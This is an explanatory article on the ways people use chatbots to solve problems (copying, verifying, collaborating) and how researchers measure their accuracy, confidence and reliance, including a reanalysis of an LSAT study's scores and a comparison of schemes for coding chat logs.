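# Copying, verifying and collaborating: how people use a chatbot to solve problems, and what each way means for accuracy

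## Three ways of using a chatbot, and how accuracy is measured

Many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for problems that have a right answer, like homework exercises, failing code or test questions. Researchers in psychology, education and human-computer interaction sort users by how they divide the work with the chatbot, then compare how many answers the users get right and how many they believe they got right.

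A single test question shows how the three ways differ. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT open beside each problem. In one problem, roughly, an author states that there is proof people can fool the lie detector, and that the machine is worthless if a liar truly knows he is lying. People had to choose what the author implied from five options: the lie detector is worthless at times, it is a useless device, nobody can fool it every time, a good liar can fool it, or it is often inaccurate. Suppose the correct answer is "worthless at times" and the chatbot's first reply is "a good liar can fool it".

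Dana pastes the whole question into the chat, reads the reply and marks "a good liar can fool it".

Milo reads the passage first. He notices from the "if" in the second sentence that the machine fails when the liar knows he is lying, and that the passage leaves other cases open. He settles on "worthless at times" and then asks the chatbot for its answer. The chatbot gives the other option, with a fluent paragraph of reasons. Milo decides that these reasons sound better than his own and switches to the chatbot's answer.

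The chatbot's first reply to Priya is also "a good liar can fool it", but she asks where the passage mentions skill at lying. The chatbot drops that option in its next reply. She then points out that "often" and "every time" go beyond the text, and asks for the second sentence in plainer words. After four exchanges, she marks "worthless at times".

Dana copied, Milo verified and Priya collaborated. *Copying* means giving the chatbot the question unchanged and accepting its answer with little or no checking. *Verifying* means forming one's own answer and using the chatbot to check it, or checking the chatbot's answer against one's own reasoning or another source. *Collaborating* means working on the problem over several exchanges, with both the person and the chatbot contributing steps. Fernandes and colleagues found similar groups in participants' written descriptions of their own use, though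 their verifying group is narrower because it includes only people who had worked out an answer independently.

None of these definitions depends on the result. If the chatbot's first reply had been right, Dana would have earned the point with the least effort of the three.

The same person may copy the answer to a tedious question and verify the next one, so Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, classify stretches of work instead of people. Each stretch is a run of consecutive messages about one piece of knowledge, together with a record of what the student then did to the code, which a chat log alone doesn't show. They rate each stretch on two three-level scales, one for how the student asked for help and one for how the student used the reply. These ratings can differ, since a student may ask a precise question but paste in the reply unchanged, or ask for the whole solution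 and then rework it.

### Help-seeking and cognitive offloading

Psychologists drew a related distinction long before chatbots. Early studies had treated asking for help as a sign of dependence. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, objected that researchers had considered the drawbacks of asking for help but overlooked those of not asking. She distinguished two kinds of request. In *executive* help-seeking, the learner wants someone else to solve the problem. In *instrumental* help-seeking, the learner asks for only enough help to solve the problem alone, typically a hint or an explanation. She thought some problems call for executive requests, and that the harm comes from continuing to rely on others for more help than the learner needs.

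Aleven, Stahl and colleagues (2003), in *Help seeking and help design in interactive learning environments*, reviewed research on computer-based teaching programs that offer help on demand, prompted by evidence that learners were not using that help effectively. These programs often gave hints in steps. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) points out that chatbots tend to give a complete explanation, much like the last hint in a series, rather than giving hints in steps. A student who asks for a small hint may therefore receive the full solution.

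Researchers have also used this distinction to code chat logs. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, label each session in a university mathematics course as help-seeking (the student wants explanation or guidance), answer-seeking (the student wants the complete solution) or other. The label that fits can change during a session. In one session they reproduce, the chatbot responds to a proof problem with guiding questions, and the student presses harder at each turn until they simply ask for the answer. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) applies the executive and instrumental labels to single requests from adolescents. In its provisional coding, about 86 percent of the median student's requests were instrumental, so the typical student made both kinds.

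Copying comes close to executive help-seeking, and collaborating often resembles instrumental help-seeking. Verifying doesn't fit either very well, because the person already has an answer and wants to know whether it is right. For this or a similar reason, *Regulating the AI Tutor* treats verification as a separate category, alongside answer-seeking and questions about concepts and procedures.

The two literatures also measure performance differently. Research on help-seeking mostly measures *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does without the helper, before or after using it. A study of accuracy with a chatbot counts right answers while the chatbot is available. An executive request to a reliable helper can produce the right answer without teaching the person anything, so a pattern of use may score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

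A second older idea is cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce what a task requires of the mind, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. According to the summary of the paper in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, how readily people offload depends on how demanding the task would otherwise be and how good they think they are at it. People can misjudge their ability, and then they offload too much or too little.

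People can offload some or all of a problem to a chatbot. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) imagine a student with a mathematics problem. The student might let the chatbot submit the answer, let it answer and then review the solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. All three patterns of use involve offloading. Dana handed over the whole problem, Milo did the solving but handed over part of the checking, and Priya handed over individual steps. "Cognitive surrender", a term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is narrower than offloading and means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

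### Scores, estimates and confidence

Suppose Milo goes on to take a test of 20 such questions and gets 14 right, which is his *actual score*. Afterwards he guesses that he got 17 right, which is his *estimated score*. His *overestimation* is the estimated score minus the actual score, here 3 points. If he had guessed 12, the difference would be negative and he would have underestimated himself.

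An estimate of how many answers are correct can be accurate by luck. A person who trusts three wrong answers and doubts three right ones will still name the right total, without knowing which answers are right. Researchers therefore also ask for *confidence per answer*. Fernandes and colleagues had participants rate their confidence after each problem on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain".

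*Confidence sensitivity*, the useful property of these ratings, is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For every possible cut-off on the slider, the researcher plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then takes the area under the resulting curve. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is what random guessing would give, 1 is perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means that the person tended to be surer when wrong.

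Milo rates his confidence in two right answers at 90 and 60, and in two wrong answers at 70 and 40. These make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in three of them (90 against 70, 90 against 40, 60 against 40), so the AUC is 0.75. If he had added ten points to every rating, the AUC would still be 0.75. Being too confident overall and being unable to tell good answers from bad are therefore separate failings.

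### Accepting and overriding the chatbot's answer

Scores do not show how a person handled the chatbot's mistakes. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the common definitions, in which *overreliance* is accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

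*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this vocabulary to research on human advice that used the "judge-advisor" set-up, in which one person receives advice from another and decides what to do with it. Similar experiments with AI typically used systems that output a single label, so researchers could treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting that label.

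Some researchers use a stricter measure, which also takes account of what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out its four outcomes:

| First answer | AI system's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
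| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

On the lie-detector question, Milo over-relied by either definition, because he had the right answer and gave it up. Dana over-relied only by the broad definition, which is accepting the chatbot's answer when it is wrong. The stricter measure cannot include her because she never formed a first answer, and this limits its use for studying copying. Requiring a first answer from everyone does not solve the problem, because it pushes every participant towards verifying. The broad definition can cover all three patterns.

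An *override* is a final answer that differs from the one the chatbot gave. Steven Shaw, who studies cognitive surrender, recommends in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that experimenters let people consult a live chatbot if they wish, then record whether they follow or override it. An override can correct a wrong answer, discard a right one or, on a question with five options, replace one wrong answer with another. In a long conversation, it may be unclear whether there was an override. Priya's final answer contradicts the chatbot's first reply but matches the answer the conversation ended on, so the researcher has to decide which reply counts.

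### Two baselines: the person alone and the chatbot alone

Milo's score of 14 out of 20 is good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Suppose he would have scored 11 without help, and the chatbot's own answers were right on 15 questions. Using the chatbot gained him three points, but he would have gained four by accepting all of its answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names these two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that the person with the chatbot beats the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair beats both the person alone and the chatbot alone. Milo's result is augmentation without synergy. With a score of 17, he would have had both. A stronger solver who gets 17 alone and 16 with the same chatbot has neither, even though she beats the chatbot, because the help lowered her score.

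When the chatbot gives one answer per question, simple bookkeeping connects overrides to synergy:

pair's score = chatbot's score + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

Suppose Milo overrode the chatbot six times. The chatbot was wrong on three of those questions, and Milo chose the right option on two of them and another wrong option on the third. On the other three, he replaced a right answer with a wrong one. His score is then 15 + 2 − 3 = 14. He also accepted two of the chatbot's five wrong answers, which counts as overreliance. Dana, who overrides nothing, scores 15. To beat the chatbot, a person must correct more errors than they introduce, and the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether they did.

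The formula applies to the answers a person saw. A chatbot may answer the same question differently in another session, so the baseline for the chatbot alone is an estimate. Fernandes and colleagues averaged 100 runs of ChatGPT to get theirs.

Which baseline to use depends on the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that augmentation is the relevant test where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the machine. Otherwise, people would use whichever of the two performs better, so a combination has to beat both to be worthwhile. Many experiments cannot test this because they never ran the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone.

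The person-alone baseline also has a weakness. A person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without help, so researchers often compare different people. Fernandes and colleagues first used scores from an earlier sample that had worked through the same 20 problems without AI, then recruited their own unaided group for a second study. Such a comparison can establish augmentation for a group on average, but not how much copying helped the people who copied, since their unaided scores may differ from those of the people who verified or collaborated.

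## Three patterns on a law school admission test

The lie-detector question comes from an experiment that recorded how many problems people solved with a chatbot and how they said they had used it. Fernandes and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025. The paper contains two studies, and the results by pattern of use come from the first, which had 246 participants. The groups who copied, verified and collaborated probably got nearly the same number of answers right, though they differed in how many they thought they had got right. The paper's table shows a much lower score for the people who verified, but that figure is almost certainly a misprint, so this comparison uses the likely correct one.

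### What the participants did

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is an entrance exam for US law schools. Its logical reasoning questions require no legal knowledge.

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 274 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They dropped 13 who failed an attention check, 13 who finished too quickly and 2 who gave impossible responses, such as an estimated score higher than the number of questions. The remaining 246 were about 40 on average, and 167 of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 13 had ever taken the LSAT, and they did no better than the rest, averaging 12.38 right answers against 13.01.

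Each participant answered the same 20 questions in random order. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. For each question, participants had to send the chatbot at least one message, wait for the reply, choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. They could send as many more messages as they liked. A button let them copy the question and its answer options to paste into the chat. The session took 42 minutes on average.

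Before they started, participants also predicted how many of the 20 questions they would get right with the chatbot, how many they would get right without it, and how many the chatbot would get right by itself. After the last question, they answered the same items again in the past tense. Their estimated score is the number they then thought they had got right with the chatbot. They also filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI and described in their own words how they had used the chatbot.

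Parts of this design probably affected how many people fell into each pattern. The button made copying very easy. The compulsory message meant that nobody could solve an easy question alone, as many people would at home, and Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match ordinary use. Removing the fastest participants may have reduced the share who copied, because a person who pastes in 20 questions and accepts 20 answers finishes early. The share of people in each pattern could therefore be quite different in another set-up.

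### Scores with and without the chatbot

| | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Participants using ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone (average of 100 runs) | 13.65 |
| An earlier sample working without AI | 9.45 |
| What participants using ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.50 |

On average, participants scored about 3.5 points more than the unaided sample (augmentation) but slightly less than the chatbot alone (no synergy). They overestimated their scores by 3.5 points.

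The size of the augmentation is less certain than it looks, because the unaided scores come from different people. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths gave the 20 questions to 3,543 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a flat three dollars each. They took about 23 minutes on average. They were also much better at judging their scores, estimating 10.86 on average against an actual 9.45.

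Jansen and colleagues repeated a 1999 study of undergraduates by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Those undergraduates averaged 12.9 out of 20 without help, almost exactly what people in the newer study scored with ChatGPT. Jansen and colleagues attributed the gap between the students and their own participants to the wider range of backgrounds on Mechanical Turk. Two thirds of the ChatGPT users had a degree, so they might well have scored above 9.45 unaided, and some of the three-and-a-half-point difference may reflect who took part.

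The spread of scores is more informative than the average. Of the 246 participants, 59 got 14 right, 55 got 15 and 22 got 16, the highest score. The other 110 scored 13 or less, with an average of 10.8.

The most likely explanation for this limit is that the chatbot gave nearly everyone the same wrong answers to the same few questions, and that nearly everyone accepted at least some of them. If people had mostly solved the problems themselves, a few strong reasoners among the 246 adults should have scored 17 or 18, as some people did without help in the sample that Jansen and colleagues tested. If the explanation is right, scores depended largely on the chatbot's answers, which left little room for one pattern of use to do better than another.

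Fernandes and colleagues also report that 136 participants, or 55 percent, did better than ChatGPT, with scores of 14, 15 or 16. But the comparison is with ChatGPT's average over 100 runs, which was 13.65. Because scores are whole numbers, ChatGPT must have scored 14 or more on many of those runs. A person who copied every answer would have had a good chance of "beating" the average, so the 55 percent doesn't show that half the participants corrected the chatbot's mistakes.

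Participants' estimates of their scores hardly changed during the session, even though they got about seven of the 20 problems wrong. Before seeing the questions, they expected on average to get 15.96 right with the chatbot's help, and afterwards they thought they had got 16.50. They believed they would have scored 11.61 without it.

On average, participants first guessed that the chatbot would get 16.54 right by itself, and later raised this to 17.74. Both averages are rough, because the guesses vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 can, so a few people must have typed a larger number. Still, the typical participant seems to have thought that the chatbot alone would do at least as well as the two of them together, which would leave little reason to do anything except copy.

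These numbers all apply to a chatbot that got about a third of the questions wrong. Language models have since become much better at this test, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports full marks. Someone who copied from such a model would score close to 20, so an estimate of 16 or 17 would be too low.

### How the researchers sorted people into patterns

Fernandes and colleagues based their categories on participants' answers to one open question at the end of the session, "Please describe how you used the AI Chatbot". They drew the categories from the answers instead of starting with a fixed list, a method called inductive thematic analysis. The four categories are shown here with the scores as published.

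| Category | Closest pattern | People | Share | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level of trust | Copying | 145 | 58.94% | 13.014 | 16.844 |
| Complementary tool | Verifying | 53 | 21.54% | 10.5 | 16.000 |
| Collaborative partner | Collaborating | 31 | 12.60% | 13.065 | 18.161 |
| Inconclusive or did not use | None | 17 | 6.91% | 13.302 | 16.302 |

People in the high-trust category said they pasted in the questions and accepted the chatbot's answers uncritically. Those in the complementary-tool category worked out their own answers and used the chatbot to check them. The collaborative partners described solving the problems jointly with the chatbot, using phrases such as "we did this". The last category combines people who did not find the chatbot useful with people whose descriptions were too vague to sort.

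Each person got a single label for all 20 questions. Someone who pasted in fifteen questions and argued with the chatbot over the other five had to sum that up in a sentence or two, and the label depends on which part they chose to mention. People may also misremember what they did, or make themselves sound more careful than they were.

The partner category is also hard to interpret because it depends partly on how people talk about the chatbot. Priya, who questioned the chatbot's answer over four exchanges, might write "I kept asking until the answer made sense". Dana, who pasted in the question and took the first reply, might write "we made a great team". Going by the wording alone, Dana could be counted as a partner and Priya as someone who used the chatbot as a tool. Some people in the category surely did collaborate with the chatbot over several exchanges, but the descriptions don't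 show how many.

Timing also matters because participants described their use of the chatbot after they had estimated their scores. A person who felt that the session had gone well might give a high estimate and describe the chatbot warmly, whatever they had typed. This could make the partners' estimates higher than other people's even if collaborating had no effect on how people judge their work.

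### A likely misprint in the scores by pattern

The published results put the verifiers about two and a half points below the copiers, but simple arithmetic shows that this figure is very unlikely to be right. A difference that large on a 20-question test would suggest either that working out an answer first does harm, or that the people who do so are much weaker at these problems.

Every participant got a whole number of questions right, so each group's average must be a whole number divided by the number of people in the group. Both published averages fit this, since a total of 1,887 for the 145 copiers gives 13.014 and a total of 405 for the 31 partners gives 13.065.

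The other two rows fail this test:

- **The 53 verifiers.** An average of 10.5 would need a total of 556.5, which is impossible. A total of 556 gives 10.491 and a total of 557 gives 10.509.
- **The 17 people in the last row.** An average of 13.302 would need a total of about 226.1. A total of 226 gives 13.294 and a total of 227 gives 13.353.

The 10.5 is inconsistent with the overall average, even if it is a figure such as 10.491 or 10.509 rounded to one decimal place (the other averages have three). If 246 people averaged 12.98, they got about 3,193 answers right in total. Subtracting the right answers of the copiers, the partners and 53 verifiers averaging 10.5 leaves about 345 for the 17 people in the last row, or more than 20 each on a 20-question test.

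The numbers in the last row do fit a group of 53. A total of 705 right answers divided by 53 is 13.302, and 864 estimated right answers divided by 53 is 16.302. An average over 53 people can have only 53 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings, and both numbers have one of them, so the fit is unlikely to be luck. The actual and estimated scores in the last row therefore appear to belong to the verifiers, though this is an inference from the published numbers and Fernandes and colleagues do not say it themselves.

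An average of 10.5 requires an even number of people, so it doesn't fit 17 people either, and the two rows have not simply been swapped. The 10.5 may describe only part of the last category, perhaps the people who did not find the chatbot useful, without those whose answers were vague. The paper's text also gives this category's share as 6.5 percent, which would be 16 people rather than 17. With the verifiers' average corrected to 13.302, the remaining 17 people would have averaged about 11.5, which is at least possible.

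This is how the three patterns compare after the correction:

| Pattern | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying | 53 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 3.0 |
| Copying | 145 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| Collaborating | 31 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 5.1 |

The table's actual scores are more reliable than its estimates. The copiers' published average estimate of 16.844 isn't quite possible for 145 whole-number answers, perhaps because a few people left the item blank. The overall average estimate of 16.50 also implies that the 17 unsorted people guessed only about 11 on average. They may have done so, since participants generally thought they would score between 11 and 12 without the chatbot, and some of the 17 had found it useless. But there could be a second mistake among the estimates.

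### How much the patterns differed

The corrected scores fit Fernandes and colleagues' conclusion that people's different views of the chatbot's role "did not descriptively show an effect" on performance or on how accurately people judged it. A gap of two and a half points would hardly fit that conclusion. An earlier version of the paper said the differences "did not significantly affect" either outcome, but neither version reports a significance test comparing the patterns.

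The verifiers' actual scores were on average 0.3 points higher than the copiers'. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary within each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.45 points between groups of these sizes. The difference is therefore no evidence that verifying helped. The partners and the copiers were only 0.05 points apart.

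The pattern of use may still affect accuracy, because this study was too small to detect a difference of one point out of 20, which would matter to somebody taking a real exam. With only 31 partners, the data are compatible with a true effect of collaborating anywhere from about 1.2 points worse than copying to 1.3 points better. For verifying, the range is from roughly 0.6 points worse to 1.2 points better. Fernandes and colleagues had chosen the number of participants to compare how well high and low scorers judge themselves.

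The estimated scores are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The partners' estimates were 1.3 correct answers higher than the copiers', and the gap between partners and verifiers was 1.9. Both gaps are nearly three times what chance would typically produce. The partners' estimates also varied less than the other groups' did, and most were between 16 and 20.

So the people who described the chatbot as a partner were probably more optimistic about their results, though their results were no better. This finding is tentative because it rests on 31 people and an unplanned comparison, and the estimates come from a table with at least one error. It may also reflect how cheerfully people talked about the chatbot more than how they worked with it.

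Milo's case shows how verifying could leave scores unchanged even if people did it carefully. He had the right answer to the lie-detector question and gave it up when the chatbot disagreed. Another verifier might have had a wrong answer and corrected it. If both happened about equally often, verifiers would score about the same on average as copiers. The published results can't confirm this or show how often verifiers abandoned a correct answer, because participants never recorded an answer before they consulted the chatbot.

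### What the chat logs add

The researchers also had a record of every message, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The 246 participants sent 11,944 messages while answering 20 questions each (4,920 in total), or about 2.4 messages per question.

Fernandes and colleagues filtered out messages that repeated the test question so they could study the ones people had written themselves. They used cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. They treated messages more than 95 percent similar to the test question as full copies, including the answer options. They assumed that messages between 60 and 95 percent similar contained the question without the options, and removed these too.

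This left 3,074 messages, or about six for every ten questions. Some were greetings. In others, participants asked about a particular answer option, requested clarification, tested what the chatbot could do or asked how sure it was of its reply. People who were verifying or collaborating would likely ask questions like these.

But the filter can't separate copying from the other patterns. If Milo pasted in the whole lie-detector question and added "I think it's the first option, am I right?", he would be verifying, but the filter would discard his message because almost all of it is the text of the question. The 8,870 discarded messages therefore show how often people sent the chatbot the text of a question, not how often they accepted the reply without checking it.

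Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, gives a different impression of the logs. It states that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Robin Welsch, an Aalto professor and co-author of the study, says in the release that there was usually "just one single interaction", and takes this to mean that users trusted the system blindly.

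That is hard to reconcile with an average of 2.4 messages per question. Suppose all 145 copiers sent exactly one message per question, 2,900 in total. The other 101 people would then have sent the remaining 9,044, or about four and a half per question. Most of these would also have to be copies. Even if all 3,074 messages left after filtering came from these 101 people, they would still have pasted in each question about three times, and it's hard to see why anyone would do that.

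There are several possible explanations. People may have pasted the passage and the answer options as separate messages, or quoted the question again when they followed up. The software may have recorded some messages twice. The release may also be describing the second study, because it mentions about 500 participants, half of them without AI, and extra pay for accurately judging their own performance. None of these details match the first study, in which everyone used the chatbot.

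In the first study, the evidence that most people copied comes mainly from their own descriptions. Counting messages per person in each category would be a good way to check them, because it would show whether the 145 people in the high-trust category stopped after one message and whether the 31 who wrote about a partner had longer conversations than everyone else.

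## Other ways of sorting users, and why the counts differ

Fernandes and colleagues gave each person one label for all 20 questions and classed 59 percent as copiers. Other researchers have labelled single messages, whole conversations or groups of students. Their figures for the category closest to copying, with an ordinary chatbot, range from a little under a quarter to just over half. Some of that spread reflects real differences in behaviour, and some comes from what the researchers chose to count.

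Suppose Ines answers 20 questions with a chatbot, pasting in each one. She accepts the first reply on 15 of them, which takes 15 messages. On the other five, she disputes the reply in three further messages each, so those questions take 20 messages. Of her 35 messages, 20 are pasted questions.

| Unit | Copying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 20 of 35 messages | 57% |
| Question | 15 of 20 questions | 75% |
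| Person, labelled by what she did most often | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Person, if any checking outweighs copying | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The share by prompt also depends on how long Ines argues. If she sent nine further messages on each disputed question, pasted questions would make up only 20 of 65 messages, or 31 percent, even though she copied as many answers as before. A sample of 100 people like her would contain 100 copiers under one rule for labelling people and none under the other.

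### Six schemes compared

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, sorted the prompts that students sent to ChatGPT while solving physics problems. They revised their categories for a second study, *Challenges and Opportunities of Moderating Usage of Large Language Models in Education* (2023). Amos (2023), in *Befriending ChatGPT and other superchatbots*, sorted groups of engineering students by how they used ChatGPT in a take-home exam.

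The later schemes draw on more data. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) labelled conversations from university quizzes. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed students through a short course, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) labelled the messages of people playing board games.

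| Categories | Unit coded | Data | Who chose the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, first version: copy and paste, preprocessing, postprocessing, transformation | A prompt | Chat logs of 27 students | The student |
| Physics, second version: non-reflection, preprocessing, reflection, tool substitute | A prompt or search query | 151 queries from 40 people | The student, with an assigned tool |
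| Take-home exam: elementary, brute force, probing | A group of students | Screenshots from 13 groups | The group, but using ChatGPT and assessing its replies were compulsory |
| Quizzes: 12 combinations of four yes/no labels | A conversation about one question | 315 conversations and the final answers | The student |
| Course trial: abstention, rote adoption, active trial, verification, error correction | A person, built up from single chats | Chat logs and saved drafts of 212 students | The student |
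| Board games: solution request, thinking aloud and four others | A message, which can have several labels | 1,000 messages from 250 players | The player, with a minimum of five messages in one game |

### Coding single prompts

The 27 physics students had half an hour to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students, and could use GPT-3.5. Copy and paste meant sending the whole problem unchanged. Preprocessing meant simplifying the task or preparing the chatbot first, for example by asking "Which formula gives the friction on a slope?" Postprocessing meant building on an earlier reply, as when one student asked how to get the mass of the car from the question. Transformation covered requests such as "Translate this into German".

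Krupp and colleagues counted 84 uses of copy and paste, 37 of preprocessing, 36 of postprocessing and 16 of transformation. They put copy and paste at 42 percent of cases, but it is unclear what total they used. The 84 uses are 49 percent of the 173 uses across the four categories, and 31 percent of the 272 prompts the students sent.

Counting final answers gives an even higher figure. Krupp and colleagues classed 62 percent of them as extracted from ChatGPT because the student's result appeared somewhere in the chatbot's replies. One student serves as an example of two patterns. The student primed the chatbot before asking physics questions, which is preprocessing, but said in an interview, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

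Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of how well two coders agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krupp and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for grading the students' answers, but none for sorting the prompts.

Their second study had 40 participants, two problems and four tools: a search engine, an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that offered three answers to choose from, and one that gave only hints. Non-reflection now covered pasting in all or part of a problem or searching for it online. Preprocessing covered rewording the question or trying to change the chatbot's behaviour ("Stop giving hints and solve it"). Asking for a formula moved from preprocessing to reflection, which also covered asking for explanations and making corrections such as "You forgot the friction". Tool substitute meant using the chatbot as a calculator or translator.

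Changes like these can alter the counts even if people behave as before. Copy and paste made up about 4 percent of search-engine queries in the first study, while non-reflection made up 28 percent in the second. At least part of the increase probably comes from the new definition, because the first study classed attempts to find the problem online as transformation. Two experts coded the queries independently and settled their differences by discussion, but Krupp and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed.

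Li and colleagues let a message have more than one label. Their participants solved Connect Four or Othello puzzles with help from GPT-5.5. They label "What should I do now?" as a solution request and "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities" as thinking aloud. "Is column 3 good?" falls under a separate label, common ground question. The other labels cover thanks, questions about the rules or the board, and remarks about the conversation itself.

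In Connect Four, 38 percent of messages contained a solution request and 36 percent contained thinking aloud. A message can count toward both figures, since a player can explain a plan and ask for the best move at the same time.

This scheme has the most thorough reliability checks of the six. Three language models labelled each message by majority vote, and Li and colleagues compared the results with a human coder's labels on a blind sample of 150 messages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 for solution requests and 0.62 for thinking aloud. Requests for an answer are apparently much easier to recognise than reasoning, so counts of collaborating are likely to be less reliable than counts of copying.

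### Coding conversations about quiz questions

Zheng and colleagues collected their data at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was still new to many students. The students were in a programme where they normally solved problems together, led by a more experienced student. For three weeks, GPT-4 replaced these leaders for the first 30 minutes of each session, while the students worked on quiz problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. Of the 216 students given the chatbot, 182 used it on at least one problem.

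For each conversation, the researchers asked whether the chatbot's replies were factually correct, whether they addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. They treated every wrong reply as irrelevant, which leaves 12 possible combinations instead of 16.

| Chatbot's replies | Followed, right answer | Followed, wrong answer | Not followed, right answer | Not followed, wrong answer |
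|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Each combination has its own name or shares one with another combination. For instance, the 65 conversations in the first cell are "appropriate reliance", and the 66 next to them are "failed application". To illustrate the difference, two students asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and got the same correct reply. One divided by a temperature of 293 and was right, while the other divided by 20, presumably because they forgot to convert degrees Celsius to kelvin.

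Both count as following the chatbot, although neither copied an answer from it. Following therefore covers far more than copying, so the 52 percent of conversations in which students followed the chatbot can't be compared with the 59 percent who copied on the law school test.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on the chatbot. They base this on 46 conversations in which a student ignored good advice and got the question wrong, compared with far fewer in which a student followed bad advice to a wrong answer. But the chatbot was factually correct in 82 percent of conversations, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice.

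Students followed 62 percent of correct and relevant replies and 54 percent of wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have been cautious overall, but these rates provide little evidence that they were more cautious about wrong replies than about correct ones.

The last row of the table is also odd, because students who followed wrong replies got the question right 17 times out of 30, slightly more often than students who followed correct and relevant ones. This is probably because the "wrong" label applies to everything the chatbot wrote in the conversation, so a single false statement is enough, even if a correct answer to the quiz question follows.

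GPT-4o assigned the first three labels. Human experts had labelled 30 conversations, used three to five of them as examples for the model, and compared its labels with theirs on the rest. They agreed more than 85 percent of the time, but that figure is based on fewer than 30 conversations and isn't corrected for chance agreement. If the chatbot was correct about 82 percent of the time, a labeller who marked every conversation as correct would match the experts on that label nearly as often as GPT-4o did.

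The label for following is the least certain. The instructions to GPT-4o include the caveat that "it is hard to identify whether students follow GPT's idea" without knowing what the student was thinking. In the entropy example, the researchers' explanation of the failed application describes the student as not following the reply, which contradicts the label.

To check for copying, Zheng and colleagues measured how similar each student's prompts were to the quiz question. The average was 0.50, where 1 would mean nearly identical text. They infer that students mostly asked their own questions. This is probably true of most students, but the scores vary enough that a minority may have pasted in questions almost whole. Close similarity to the question was the best predictor that a student would follow the chatbot.

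Zheng and colleagues also put each student's conversations in order to see whether students changed their approach after a failure. They report that unsuccessful patterns often persisted. The evidence is thin, because 87 of the 182 students had only one conversation and the most common sequence of two occurred just five times.

### Coding groups and people

Amos tested a way of setting take-home exams that would still work if students had ChatGPT. He gave two questions on the mechanical behaviour of materials to 78 second-year students at the National Institute of Technology in Tiruchirappalli, India. They worked in 13 groups of six and had 15 days. Each group had to put the questions to ChatGPT, hand in screenshots of the prompts and replies, comment on their accuracy, and write its own conclusion.

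A couple of the 13 groups entered each exam question word for word and stopped after one reply. Amos calls this approach elementary, and he also applies the label to a group that hadn't clearly separated ChatGPT's text from its own. One group used brute force, sending the same prompt about seven times, asking ChatGPT to pick the best of its replies, and then asking for a few clarifications. Most groups were probing, sending a different question each time, such as "Why would that alloy fail sooner?", until the reply convinced them. If "a couple" means two, three groups were elementary and about nine were probing.

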